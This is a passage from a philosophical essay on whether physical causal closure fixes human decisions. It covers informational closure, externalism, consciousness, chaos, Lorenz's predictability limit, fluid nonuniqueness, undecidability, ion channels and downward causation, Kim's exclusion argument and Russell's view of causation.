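List answers that "possible for the agent" should mean compatible with the agent's psychological state, rather than with the full microstate. Whether this is the kind of possibility free will requires is a separate question that doesn't affect step 4, because List assumes that each microstate determines one agential state. So if the particles are deterministic, the actual microstate at seven o'clock determines what the person does, even if their psychological state allowed other actions.

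### Closed higher levels

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, extend the idea of meshing to systems that involve chance. They call a higher level *informationally closed* if knowing the microscopic details would not improve predictions of that level. If *X* is the microscopic process and *Z* the higher-level one, the condition is

*I*(past of *Z*; future of *Z*) = *I*(past of *X*; future of *Z*),

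where *I* measures how much information one thing gives about another.

They call the higher level *causally closed* if every microscopic difference that affects its future also shows up at that level. (This is not the causal closure of step 1, which concerns physics as a whole.) They prove that the two conditions are equivalent. Their model is software. When a computer adds *a* and *b*, the result depends on the two numbers and not on the details of the transistors. *Emergence* (McKenzie 2025), a survey covering physics, biology and the social sciences, treats closure as what makes a level of description well defined.

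A gas in two connected chambers is a simple case. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the probability that the left side loses one is 0.75*q*, whichever 30 they are. Once we know the number on the left, learning the position of every molecule would not improve our prediction of how that number changes.

Rosas and colleagues find the same thing in the Hopfield network, a standard model of memory in which each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1). The connections between neurons store patterns, and the network tends to move from a partial match towards the full pattern. Suppose a network of 100 neurons stores one pattern, and 80 neurons currently match it. The overlap is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. The connections then give each neuron an input of +0.6 if it is on in the pattern and −0.6 if it is off. These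 inputs are the same for all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 80 matching neurons. The current overlap therefore determines the probabilities of all later overlaps, so recall takes place on a closed higher level.

This makes it plausible that some mental processes are insensitive to microscopic detail. It is not evidence that thoughts in general are, since real neurons are not simple switches and their connections change. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their method is difficult to apply to data from large systems. A closed higher level is consistent with step 4, because the state of the 100 neurons still fixes the overlap, even though different states can have the same overlap.

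Their definition also has a consequence for List's view. If the particles are deterministic, a complete microscopic description predicts every later thought perfectly. For the psychological level to be closed, a psychological description would have to predict those thoughts equally well, so the level could not branch. On deterministic physics, then, agents can have branching futures only if microscopic details would improve our predictions of what they do.

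### Thoughts that depend on the world outside

So far we have treated thoughts as if the state of the brain were enough to fix them. *Externalists* deny this, because they hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. Hilary Putnam's famous example from the 1970s is a planet just like Earth, except that its lakes and taps contain a liquid with a different chemical formula. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". When somebody there expects rain, Putnam would say, they are thinking about that other liquid, even if their brain is in the same state as the brain of someone expecting rain on Earth. (Human brains contain a lot of water, so the two could not really be exact duplicates, but the example works equally well with a metal that neither person's body contains.)

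If externalism is true, the microstate of a brain does not fix the content of its thoughts. This is a problem for the claim that your neurons determine everything you think, but not for Rovelli, whose base is larger than one person's body. He only needs a slightly larger starting state, a ball of radius *ct* + *r* instead of *ct*, to fix the surroundings out to a distance *r* as well as the brain. Including the whole Earth adds at most about 13,000 kilometres to a radius of more than a billion kilometres.

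If Donald Davidson is right, two people can match in every particle now and still differ in what they are thinking about, because their pasts differ. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact copy of him. The copy would greet his friends by name, but Davidson held that it could not recognise or remember them, since it had never met them.

A defender of step 4 can respond by applying *σ* to a microphysical history instead of a momentary state. The person's past is already settled at seven o'clock, so including it leaves the later outcome just as fixed. But the defender must give up the simpler claim that the present arrangement of the particles is always enough. The history isn't needed to fix movements, since Davidson's copy would close its hand around an umbrella exactly as Davidson would.

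### Conscious experience

Many people accept that particles fix what a person does but doubt that they fix what the person feels. Most physicalists think that the physical facts *necessitate* experience, so that an exact physical duplicate of our world without pain is impossible. David Chalmers argues that we can coherently imagine a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences, and that such a creature is therefore possible, though not under the laws of our world. On his view, extra laws of nature connect physical states with experiences. Physicalists reply that people can imagine impossible things. For example, someone who knew no chemistry could have imagined water without hydrogen.

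Neither side has to reject step 4 for the actual world. Chalmers agrees that two people in the actual world who are in the same physical state would have the same experiences, but holds that the laws of physics alone do not guarantee it. If Chalmers is right, the argument from closure applies to experience only if its "laws" include the extra ones as well as the laws of physics.

If step 1 is true, the extra laws make no difference to behaviour, because nothing non-physical changes the chances of what the particles do. A zombie in the same microstate and surroundings as a conscious person would be exactly as likely to pick up the umbrella, complain about the weather and insist that it was conscious. Anyone who thinks the feeling of being wet changes those chances, over and above the physical state of the brain, is objecting to step 1.

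## What being impossible to calculate does and does not show

Nobody has ever calculated from microphysics what a brain will do next, and nobody expects to. According to step 5 of the argument from closure, this doesn't affect the conclusion, because the starting state and the laws still fix the outcome or its probability. Some obstacles to the calculation are a matter of size, but others would remain however large the computer. For each obstacle, we need to know whether it leaves the future open or only stops people from predicting it.

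### The size of the calculation

The quantum description of a group of particles grows much faster than the group does. Describing a particle with two levels, such as an electron whose spin can point up or down, takes two amplitudes. Describing two such particles takes four (for up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), three takes eight, and *n* takes 2ⁿ. Independent particles would require far fewer, but particles that interact generally become entangled, so describing each one separately doesn't capture the state of the whole.

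Describing the quantum state of 300 two-level particles takes a list of 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Carroll puts the number of particles in a brain at about 10²⁷. If each had two levels, the number of amplitudes would have 3 × 10²⁶ digits.

In 2000 the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines used this growth to argue that a "theory of everything" would reveal very little about everyday matter. They estimated that computers could solve the exact equations accurately for no more than about ten particles, and they predicted that no computer would ever get past that limit. Quantum computers make that prediction look doubtful. A quantum computer has *n* two-level parts of its own, called qubits, whose joint state would take 2ⁿ numbers to write down, so it doesn't need to store the list of amplitudes. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996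 that such a machine could simulate other quantum systems with an effort that grows only modestly with their size, if each particle interacts with just a few others at a time.

Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in place as qubits, though they did not yet compute with them. Nobody knows how to get from there to 10²⁷ qubits. Still, the exponential barrier depends on the kind of machine doing the calculation, and the particles in a brain are the same whichever machine someone uses to study them.

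Neuroscientists who simulate brains model neurons rather than particles. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. This is one of the largest detailed simulations of a cortex, and it models each neuron as a branching electrical circuit that represents roughly 10¹⁵ atoms. Researchers at Fudan University have run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, by making each neuron much simpler. A model of the fruit fly's brain, based on its wiring diagram, correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. So people can sometimes predict what neurons do without microphysics, and when such a model fails, the most likely cause is something it leaves out.

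Even an unlimited computer would need the starting state as input. Measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so nobody can read off the complete state of a system that, like every brain, exists only once. Nobody could therefore forecast the umbrella decision from a full microstate, however good the instruments. It does not follow that the brain has no microstate, because the rule against copying comes from the same theory that assigns the brain one.

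### Chaos

Errors in the input matter most in chaotic systems, where small differences grow exponentially. If two copies of a system start a distance *δ* apart, then after a time *t* they are about *δe*^(*λt*) apart, where *λ* is the system's Lyapunov exponent. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after

*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*).

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which makes *λ* about 0.35 per day, and that an error of 10 degrees makes the forecast worthless. Thermometers accurate to a tenth of a degree then give 13 days of useful forecasts, and thermometers accurate to a hundredth give 20. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds 6.6 days. A forecast for a year ahead would require an initial error of about 10⁻⁵⁴ degrees. Temperature is an average over moving molecules, so a difference that small has no physical meaning.

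None of this means that more than one future is possible. The formula describes two copies of a system that obey the same deterministic law and differ only because they started differently. *Chaos at Fifty* (2013) contrasts this with a truly random system, in which two or more things can happen next. Physicists sometimes treat unpredictability as if it were indeterminism. Ellis quotes Philip Anderson, who observes that an expert on convection knows the equations perfectly and still cannot predict the details, and then makes the much stronger claim that universal laws do not in general produce deterministic behaviour.

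Chaos would matter to step 2 if the starting state had no exact values, as Del Santo and Gisin propose. Potter and colleagues give an example from simulations of three black holes orbiting one another, where the outcome can depend on differences smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which they describe as the smallest possible subdivision of space. They conclude that no real system of this kind could start in a state definite enough to determine its future. If they are right about lengths, the classical picture of three bodies at exact points fails. But the future would then be open because the bodies lack exact positions, and chaos would only make the consequences visible.

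### Lorenz's finite limit

Under the formula above, better instruments always extend the forecast, so no date is permanently beyond prediction. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some fluids the forecast fails after a fixed time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) distinguishes this limit, which the physicist Tim Palmer named "the real butterfly effect", from ordinary chaos.

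The limit arises because turbulent air contains swirls within swirls, and the smaller ones change faster. An error in the smallest swirls soon spoils the forecast for those of the next size up, and so on. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* gives the scaling argument: with each halving of size, the time an error needs to climb one level shrinks by a factor of 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest swirls take four days to go wrong, an error that starts infinitely small in extent needs

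4 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 10.8 days

to reach them. The first ten terms of this sum, which go down to swirls about one five-hundredth the size of the largest, make up all but two and a half hours of the total. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would extend the forecast by an afternoon at most.

In such a fluid the future no longer depends *continuously* on the starting state. Two starts that are close enough will stay close until any date we choose under ordinary chaos, but no degree of closeness is enough under Lorenz's limit. Each start can still have exactly one future. Suppose a rule keeps a quantity at zero if it is exactly zero, but turns any positive quantity, however small, into 1 within the hour. Anyone whose measurements had even the slightest error could not be sure what would happen to a quantity that seemed to be zero, even though the rule fixes what happens to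 each quantity.

Uniqueness can also fail, though, and mathematicians have recently proved that it does for idealised fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with friction and treat them as continuous, with no molecules. *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation* (2025) gives a computer-assisted proof that infinitely many different flows can follow from one starting state, even when nothing stirs the fluid. Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Viscous Cascade Construction of Nonunique Leray–Hopf Solutions*, reach a similar result by analysis alone, using a method that resembles Lorenz's cascade. The starting state is an infinite nest of swirls around one point. If each swirl were half the size of the one outside it, it would move twice as fast and contain half the energy, so the speed would grow without limit towards the centre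 while the total energy stayed finite. A disturbance grows at one swirl and passes to the next larger one. Hou and colleagues start the disturbance at smaller and smaller swirls, shrinking its initial size to nothing while its later effect remains, so that in the limit flows with exactly the same starting state develop differently.

A fluid that starts smoothly has only one possible future as long as its velocity does not vary too steeply from place to place, but that guarantee can end. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid initially at rest can speed up without limit in a finite time under a smooth force. The company's AI system found the proof in September. By November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, also relying heavily on AI, had proved that a fluid already in motion can do the same without any force, as Tao (2026) reports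 in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

So the fluid equations would be a bad foundation for the argument from closure. But real fluids consist of molecules, which is why, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the result has no immediate practical consequences. OpenAI notes that where the equations break down, one would have to track each particle individually, which means going back to the microphysics.

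Ellis draws the opposite conclusion. He reports that Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) found Lorenz's limit to be real for some starting states but not others. He takes this to show that the weather is not causally closed, and adds that "the underlying physics at the particle level cannot have been causally closed either". The claim about particles does not follow, because a higher level can branch while every microstate has a single successor, as the case of microstates 1 to 4 showed. If two storms begin with the same winds and end differently, it is natural to look for the difference in details that a description of the winds leaves out.

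Potter and colleagues have a better argument because they include those details. They cite Bandak and colleagues (2024), who found that turbulence can amplify even the random jostling of molecules to the largest scales within a few turns of the biggest swirls. If quantum chance affects the jostling, it also affects next month's weather, and therefore who carries an umbrella. This is a real argument against a single fixed future, but it depends on quantum chance and leaves the probabilities of different kinds of weather as definite as before.

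### No shortcut

Astronomers can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without working through every day in between. Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many systems allow no such shortcut, a property he calls *computational irreducibility*. His favourite example is a row of black and white cells that updates in steps by a simple rule. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour is black, and white otherwise. If the left neighbour is black, the two outcomes are swapped. Starting from one black cell, the middle cell is successively black, black, white, black and black, and the sequence continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram conjectures that the only general way to learn its colour at step one million is to do about a million steps' worth of work.

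If brains are irreducible in this sense, nobody without faster hardware can work out what a brain will do much sooner than the brain does it. But the cellular automaton's rule permits exactly one next row at each step, so anyone who starts with the same black cell will get the same colours at step one million. Irreducibility therefore doesn't support the idea that the future is open, but it does show that a fixed future can be largely unforeseeable.

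### No general method

Some problems have no general method of solution. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code, then stops if the answer is "runs for ever" and runs for ever if the answer is "stops", so the first program's answer would be wrong in either case.

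Physical systems that act as computers can have the same problem. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle that can carry out any computation as it moves through a suitably designed force field, with the digits of its position serving as memory. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region depends on whether the program stops. No method can answer every such question, even given the exact starting position, so this obstacle is stronger than chaos. In 2021 Robert Cardona and colleagues found a steady flow of frictionless fluid, in a curved three-dimensional space, where the path of a drifting speck can also carry out any computation.

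Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf (2015) proved a similar result about materials. A material has a *spectral gap* if a definite minimum of energy separates its lowest state from the next one up. They constructed a family of idealised materials for which no single procedure can correctly determine in every case whether there is a gap. Each material still either has a gap or lacks one, just as each program either stops or does not. It is therefore misleading here to describe undecidable questions as "neither true nor false", as one of the researchers does in a press account on Solar Daily.

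All of these results depend on something infinite. Moore's particle must have a position specified to unlimited digits, and molecular motion in a warm brain would scramble all but the first few. The materials are infinitely large, and someone with enough computing power could calculate the energies of any finite piece. A computer with finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. With 300 bits of memory it has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so running it for 2³⁰⁰ steps would always show whether it stops. The question is therefore decidable, although no one could run that many steps in practice.

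The question about the umbrella also has a deadline, since we are asking only what the person does by eight o'clock. Turing's problem, by contrast, is whether a program will *ever* stop. To find out whether it stops within a million steps, we can run it for a million steps and see.

Even a system's state at a specified time can be impossible to compute. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave whose initial form a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy, although no computer can do this for its form a moment later. The initial wave is too jagged to be realistic, but the wave equation has only one solution for that starting state, and their proof relies on this. The example is therefore a clear mathematical case of a future that is completely fixed but impossible to compute.

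### When the brain hears the prediction

A person can behave like Turing's contrary program. Suppose a predictor tells someone at the front door, "You will take the umbrella", and the person leaves it behind out of stubbornness. If the predictor had said the opposite, the person would have taken it. Let 1 stand for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it. If the announced prediction is *p*, the outcome is 1 − *p*, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies *p* = 1 − *p*. So no prediction about the umbrella that is announced to this person can come true, however much the predictor knows.

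An electronic switch that turns a lamp off when it receives the signal "on", and on when it receives "off", would be just as impossible to predict correctly if the prediction were sent to it, but nobody thinks such a switch has an open future. The predictor's announcement is one of the causes of what happens next. If the starting state includes the predictor, it fixes both the announcement and the switch's response. A second predictor can write the result down and seal it in an envelope without contradiction.

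An announced *probability* can be correct even when hearing it affects what the person does. Suppose a person who hears "There is a chance *p* that you will take the umbrella" takes it with probability 1 − *p*. The announcement "fifty per cent" is then exactly correct. Whenever the true chance varies smoothly with the announced one, at least one announcement is accurate, though it may be hard to find.

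David Wolpert (2008) proved a much more general limit. For any device that people can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe, however powerful, there is some question it cannot answer correctly. The device could be a computer, a measuring instrument or a scientist with a good memory. The simplest such question is "Will your answer to this be no?" If the device answers yes, the correct answer was no, and vice versa. Wolpert also proved that two devices that people can set up independently cannot both predict everything about each other.

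These theorems hold even if the laws are deterministic and the device can do things that no ordinary computer could. They rule out a Laplacian intelligence inside the universe that can predict everything, including itself. But Wolpert's proof treats each possible history of the universe as complete and definite, including what the device answers. The theorem limits what a part of the universe can correctly report about the whole, which is compatible with the universe having a single future.

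### Limits on "in principle"

A more serious objection concerns the phrase *in principle*. The steps so far have assumed that the imaginary calculator has unlimited time and memory. Paul Davies argued in the 2000s that physicists are not entitled to assume this, because the universe contains a limited amount of both.

He relied on an estimate that Lloyd published in 2002. A system with energy *E* can pass through at most 2*E*/π*ħ* distinguishable states per second, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰ for a kilogram of matter. Lloyd applied this limit to all the energy in the observable universe over its whole history and found that the universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. Its matter and radiation could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, which is too few to list the amplitudes for 300 two-level particles.

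Davies followed Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, in denying that laws of nature are perfect mathematical statements that exist apart from the world. He argued that if the whole universe could not carry out a calculation, it makes no sense to say that the result is fixed "in principle". Since 2⁴⁰⁰ is more than 10¹²⁰, the laws would no longer fix how general states of about 400 entangled particles behave. That would leave room for new principles in complex systems, including living ones.

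Defenders of the argument from closure can reply that the future can be fixed without being computed. No equation has to be solved for a stone to roll down a hill. Three hundred entangled atoms fit easily into a laboratory, even though we would need 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers to write down their state. The argument's claim that *T* assigns one successor to each microstate is about which states follow which, and it can be true whether or not anyone can evaluate *T*.

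I think this reply succeeds against the claim that being incomputable is enough to leave an outcome open, but it simply contradicts Davies's deeper claim about what laws are. If Davies is right, the mistake lies in step 2, since the laws would not take every complete microstate to a definite result. That would be a discovery about physics, and it should have observable consequences. Davies suggested that large quantum computers could test it. If the laws become imprecise beyond 400 entangled particles, a machine with many more good qubits should make errors that ordinary noise does not explain. Some of its results would be easy to check. For example, if it factorised a very large number, anybody could multiply the factors together. Unless such failures turn up, there is little reason to think that how much the universe can compute limits what atoms do.

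Potter and colleagues make a related argument from the *Bekenstein bound*, a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. A region of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

*I* = 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2)

bits. For something with the size and mass of a human brain, this comes to roughly 3 × 10⁴² bits. This is the basis of their claim that the early universe could not have determined all later events, since they think it would have needed a "near-infinite" amount of information.

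This argument wrongly assumes that the early state would have to contain a separate description of each later event. In Wolfram's cellular automata, one black cell and an eight-bit rule can generate a pattern that goes on forever, and no library could hold a full record of it. A defender of determinism can argue that later events in the universe would likewise follow from its early state and the laws together.

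Their argument from cosmic expansion is better. As the universe grows, they say, so does the number of states it could be in, and an early state can't have determined which would occur among possibilities that did not yet exist. If a region began in one of a thousand possible states, deterministic laws can lead it to at most a thousand later ones. If a million later states are all open to it, something other than the starting state must determine which one occurs. But a determinist would deny that all million are open. The larger universe has room for more arrangements, but the dispute is about whether the laws can actually lead to each of them from some permitted starting state.

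The bound limits how many physical states a measurement could tell apart, so it also does not show that the states themselves are imprecise. Measuring a single qubit yields at most one bit, yet textbook quantum mechanics assigns the qubit exact amplitudes, such as 0.6 and 0.8, from a continuous range. A brain could therefore have a definite quantum state even if there is a finite limit on what anyone can read from it.

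### Coyne's charge against Ellis

The biologist Jerry Coyne says that Ellis conflates determinism with predictability throughout an essay he wrote for the magazine Aeon. Coyne's response to the essay is *Another paper claiming (but failing) to give evidence for libertarian free will* (2020), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

The charge is fair for much of what Ellis writes about weather. He infers from the failure of forecasts that microphysics is not causally closed, without supporting the inference. He also writes that "setting" initial data with infinite precision is impossible. This could mean that no experimenter can do it or that nature has no infinitely precise data, and only the second would leave the future open.

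The charge does not apply to some other passages. In the Aeon essay, Ellis remarks that nobody could predict a change in your brain from its earlier connections, because those connections held no information about the car crash that was about to happen. The prediction fails because the neurons' state does not fix the outcome, which also depends on what arrives from outside. Ellis's reasoning about quantum events is also legitimate, because he infers that the outcome cannot be predicted because it is not fixed.

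Coyne and Ellis also mean different things by determinism. Coyne accepts that quantum events may make several futures possible. He uses the word for the view that only the laws of physics, and no non-physical will, determine what happens, which is close to causal closure. Because this view allows for randomness, Ellis's examples of unpredictable storms and mutations could not refute it even if each were irreducibly random, and it does not contradict his claim that microphysics leaves particular events unsettled.

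In a follow-up post, *George Ellis responds to my criticism of his argument for free will* (2020), Coyne suggests that anyone who doubts that molecules affect behaviour should drink a few stiff bourbons and see whether the results are predictable. If changing a brain's chemistry reliably changes what the person does, that is good evidence that behaviour depends on chemistry, though not that chemistry fixes every detail. A failed prediction is much weaker evidence that behaviour is independent of chemistry, since ignorance, chaos or a slow computer could explain the failure equally well.

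Ellis summarises Rovelli's thesis as the claim that we could "entirely deduce" what happens. Wolpert's theorem rules this out if "we" belong to the universe and want to deduce everything in it. The theorem does not rule out Rovelli's other formulation, that the microscopic evolution fixes what happens whether or not anyone can compute it.

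## Whether higher levels change what the particles do

Ellis's main objection to Rovelli is that higher levels, such as the state of a whole cell or a person's plans, affect what the particles in a brain do. This objection does not depend on what anyone can calculate. If such *downward causation* means that an ion moves differently from how the laws and the other particles would make it move, causal closure is false and the argument fails at step 1. But Ellis (2012) writes in *Recognising Top-Down Causation* that downward causation works "through the laws of physics, by setting constraints on lower level interactions". We therefore need to know whether such constraints add anything to the microphysics.

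### How an ion channel opens and shuts

Ellis's best case is the voltage-gated ion channel. When a neuron is at rest, its inside is about 70 millivolts below its outside. If the voltage inside rises, the electric field pushes positively charged segments of the channel protein outwards, the protein changes shape, and a pore opens. Sodium ions flow in through the pore, and their positive charge raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. Within about a millisecond, part of each sodium channel blocks its pore, while slower channels let potassium ions out and bring the voltage back down, which completes the spike.

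*The principles of systems biology* calls this loop the Hodgkin cycle, after Alan Hodgkin, who described the nerve impulse mathematically with Andrew Huxley in 1952. The voltage belongs to the whole cell, the opening and shutting to single molecules, and each affects the other at the same time. For a single kind of channel, a simplified version of the equations is

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −*g n* (*V* − *E*)

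d*n*/d*t* = α(*V*)(1 − *n*) − β(*V*) *n*,

where *V* is the voltage and *n* is the fraction of channels that are open. *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, *g* measures how easily ions would flow if every channel were open, and *E* is the voltage at which the flow would stop. The first equation gives the effect of the channels on the voltage. The second gives the effect of the voltage on the channels, because the rates of opening (α) and shutting (β) depend on *V*.

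Ellis and Kopel (2019), in *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics*, reduce the second equation to a rule: if the voltage is above a threshold, let ions flow, and otherwise do not. They acknowledge that real channels follow a smooth curve. They argue that the basic laws of physics contain no such rules. Evolution produced the channel and its threshold, and the ions have to move as the channel permits.

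Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, expresses the idea using the Hamiltonian, the function that gives a system's energy and generates its motion. For one ion in a channel it might be

*H* = *p*²/2*m* + *U*(*x*, *a*(*t*)),

where *p* is the ion's momentum, *m* its mass and *x* its position, and *a*(*t*) is the shape of the channel at time *t*. While the channel is shut, the potential energy *U* has a high barrier in the pore, and when the channel opens the barrier drops. The ion's starting state does not determine when this will happen. Ellis concludes that the lower-level physics "is not causally closed".

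### Adding the channel's atoms

Ellis is right about the ion on its own. But the channel consists of tens of thousands of atoms, and a complete microstate includes them all. If their positions are *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, their momenta *P*₁ to *P*ₙ and their masses *M*₁ to *M*ₙ, the Hamiltonian becomes

*H* = *p*²/2*m* + Σ *P*ⱼ²/2*M*ⱼ + *W*(*x*, *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ),

where *W* is the energy of the forces among all these particles. Time no longer appears as a separate ingredient. The earlier term *U*(*x*, *a*(*t*)) was a way of representing the channel's atoms without tracking them.

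The positions of particles also determine the voltage that moves these atoms. The voltage changes by a tenth of a volt when about 6,000 ions cross each square micrometre of membrane. If we include those ions too, we add more terms of the same kind. A time-dependent term returns only if we leave out something that affects the channel, and the enlarged starting state of step 3 includes everything that can reach the channel in time.

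The two descriptions differ in how they account for energy. In the first, the ion's energy can change when the channel changes shape, with no account of where the energy came from. In the second, the total energy is constant, and the energy comes from the electric field as it pushes the channel's charged segments. The movement of these segments produces a tiny current of its own, which researchers first measured in squid nerve fibres in 1973.

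Ellis also discusses transistors, the switches in a computer. He starts with a Hamiltonian for all the electrons and nuclei in the material. It contains their kinetic energies and the electrical energy of every pair, and it does not vary with time. He then adds a time-dependent term for the voltage on the transistor's gate, which the computer's program controls. He is right that a different program would send the electrons along different paths. But the gate voltage comes from charges elsewhere in the computer, and a different program would mean different charges in the computer's memory.

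In the emails, Ellis comes close to accepting this. He agrees that the basic theories have no adjustable parameters, and says that only the versions physicists write down for particular contexts have them. He says large-scale conditions can change these parameters from one moment to the next. This argument works only if the large-scale conditions are not part of the microstate.

Ellis also argues from symmetry. The basic laws are the same everywhere, but a crystal's nuclei sit only in certain places. He argues that no averaging that respects the laws' symmetry can derive this asymmetrical structure from them. Physicists have to insert the lattice by hand, using what they know about the crystal, so Ellis calls the microphysics incomplete.

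This overlooks the difference between laws and states. The law of gravity is the same in every direction, but the Earth pulls the Moon in a particular direction because the Earth is in a particular place. In the same way, a microstate that gives the positions of the nuclei already breaks the symmetry, whether or not anyone has the concept of a crystal. (Why nuclei have definite positions is part of the measurement problem that Drossel raises.) Ellis also points to phonons, vibrations of the lattice that deflect electrons as if they were particles. Phonons exist only where there is a crystal, but they are movements of nuclei that his first Hamiltonian already includes.

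### Jupiter and a drop of water

Rovelli's example of a high-level cause is Jupiter, which made a drop of water on the beach at Marseille rise slightly higher than expected. At its closest, Jupiter's tidal effect is less than a hundred-thousandth of the Moon's, so the difference is a few thousandths of a millimetre. No physicist could calculate it by adding up the pulls of all the grains of matter in the solar system, but the concept of a planet makes the calculation easy. Yet the planet's pull on the drop is just the combined pull of its roughly 10⁵⁴ protons and neutrons. Rovelli sees no difference between this case and that of a crystal guiding electrons, or a person's excitement moving the electrons in their body.

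The ions change the voltage that controls them, whereas the drop has almost no effect on Jupiter. But this feedback does not set the ions apart from ordinary gravitating bodies, among which such loops are common. The Moon, for example, raises tides on Earth, and the tides push the Moon about 3.8 centimetres further away each year.

Ellis emphasises that nobody can deduce the constants in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations from the laws of physics, because they depend on the membrane and its evolutionary history. He takes this as proof of strong emergence. But nobody can deduce Jupiter's mass from the law of gravity either, because it depends on how much gas the young planet collected. The constants and the mass both depend on the state of the physical system as well as the laws.

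Evolution made channels that helped animals survive common, and no such process shaped Jupiter. This difference is important for explaining why channels exist and what they are for. But it would distinguish the two cases in the way Ellis needs only if an ion in a channel moved differently from how all the particles around it, including the channel's own, would make it move.

### Kim's exclusion argument

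Ellis starts from the fact that high-level things are causes and infers that microphysics is incomplete. Jaegwon Kim argued in the opposite direction. Suppose someone's decision makes their hand close around an umbrella. Kim's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The decision supervenes on a physical state of the brain but is not identical to it.
2. The movement of the hand has a sufficient physical cause.
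3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else that happens at the same time causes it, unless the event has two independent causes, as when two bullets hit a victim's heart at once.
4. Decisions and brain states are not independent causes of this kind.

*Therefore the decision does not cause the movement.*

Kim aimed to show that people who accept closure cannot also hold that minds are both distinct from matter and able to cause anything.

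Some philosophers reply that the decision and the brain state are not competing causes, any more than a bag of bricks and the bricks in it are when they push down a scale. Rovelli would reject premise 1 for a similar reason, because he comes close to identifying the decision with the brain state. Multiple realisation makes it hard to identify a *kind* of decision with one kind of brain state, but a particular decision could still be a particular physical event, as Donald Davidson argued in 1970.

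James Woodward, a philosopher of science, holds that *X* causes *Y* if some outside intervention on *X* would change *Y*. Ellis and Rovelli both use versions of this idea. Ellis defines a cause as something that reliably changes something else when we change it. Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, notes that smoking and going to hospital are both correlated with death from lung cancer, but only preventing smoking would reduce the deaths.

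Critics object that we cannot test a decision in this way, because supervenience means the decision cannot change unless the brain's microstate does. Woodward replies that the test should not require keeping the microstate the same. To find out whether a car's weight affects its braking distance, nobody tries to change the weight while keeping the weight of every part the same.

Hodgkin and Huxley intervened in this way on nerve fibres, using electrodes to hold the voltage at chosen values and measuring the resulting currents. By Woodward's standard, they showed that a property of a cell affects its molecules, and this deserves to be called downward causation. But the electrodes changed the voltage by moving charge. An intervention at the higher level is also a change to the microstate, so this kind of downward causation is compatible with closure.

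A third reply is that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet triangle, but it would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the triangle's redness caused the peck, not its particular shade. Christian List and Peter Menzies applied this to the brain. If the hand would still have closed after a slightly different pattern of firing, the intention made the difference rather than the exact pattern. They argued that in such cases the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

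Each of these replies gives a reasonable sense in which decisions cause movements, but none implies that the same complete microstate could have led to something else. List and Menzies deny that the exact firing pattern was *the cause* of the movement, but they can agree that the pattern was enough to produce it.

### Laws without causes

Rovelli takes a more radical answer to Kim from Bertrand Russell. *On Causality and Predictivity* (2026) quotes Russell's remark that in the motions of bodies that attract one another by gravity, "there is nothing that can be called a cause", "merely a formula". Rovelli agrees that the basic laws only relate events to one another. They work equally well in both directions of time, so they do not single out one event as the cause and the other as the effect.

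When two stones collide, we normally say that the collision changed their later velocities. But it is equally consistent with the mechanics to take the later velocities as given and say that without the collision the earlier ones would have been different.

A stone falling into a pond is different. Suppose it had not fallen. If we keep the pond's past the same, the water stays calm. If we keep its future the same, with rings spreading from one point, the water must earlier have been moving in some elaborate way that produced the rings without a stone. The laws of mechanics allow both histories. We dismiss the second because disturbed water settles over time, which is an example of entropy increasing. A ten-gram pebble falling one metre brings in about 10¹⁹ times the typical thermal energy of a molecule, and this energy spreads through the water. Rovelli argues that causation always gets its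 direction from processes like this.

Rovelli's *Agency in Physics* (2020) adds that treating something as an agent means ignoring some of the physical links that led to its behaviour. If we study the Moon's surface, a meteorite counts as an outside agent because we do not ask where it came from. The time-dependent term in the ion's Hamiltonian has the same status, because the modeller has not traced the physical causes of the change it describes.

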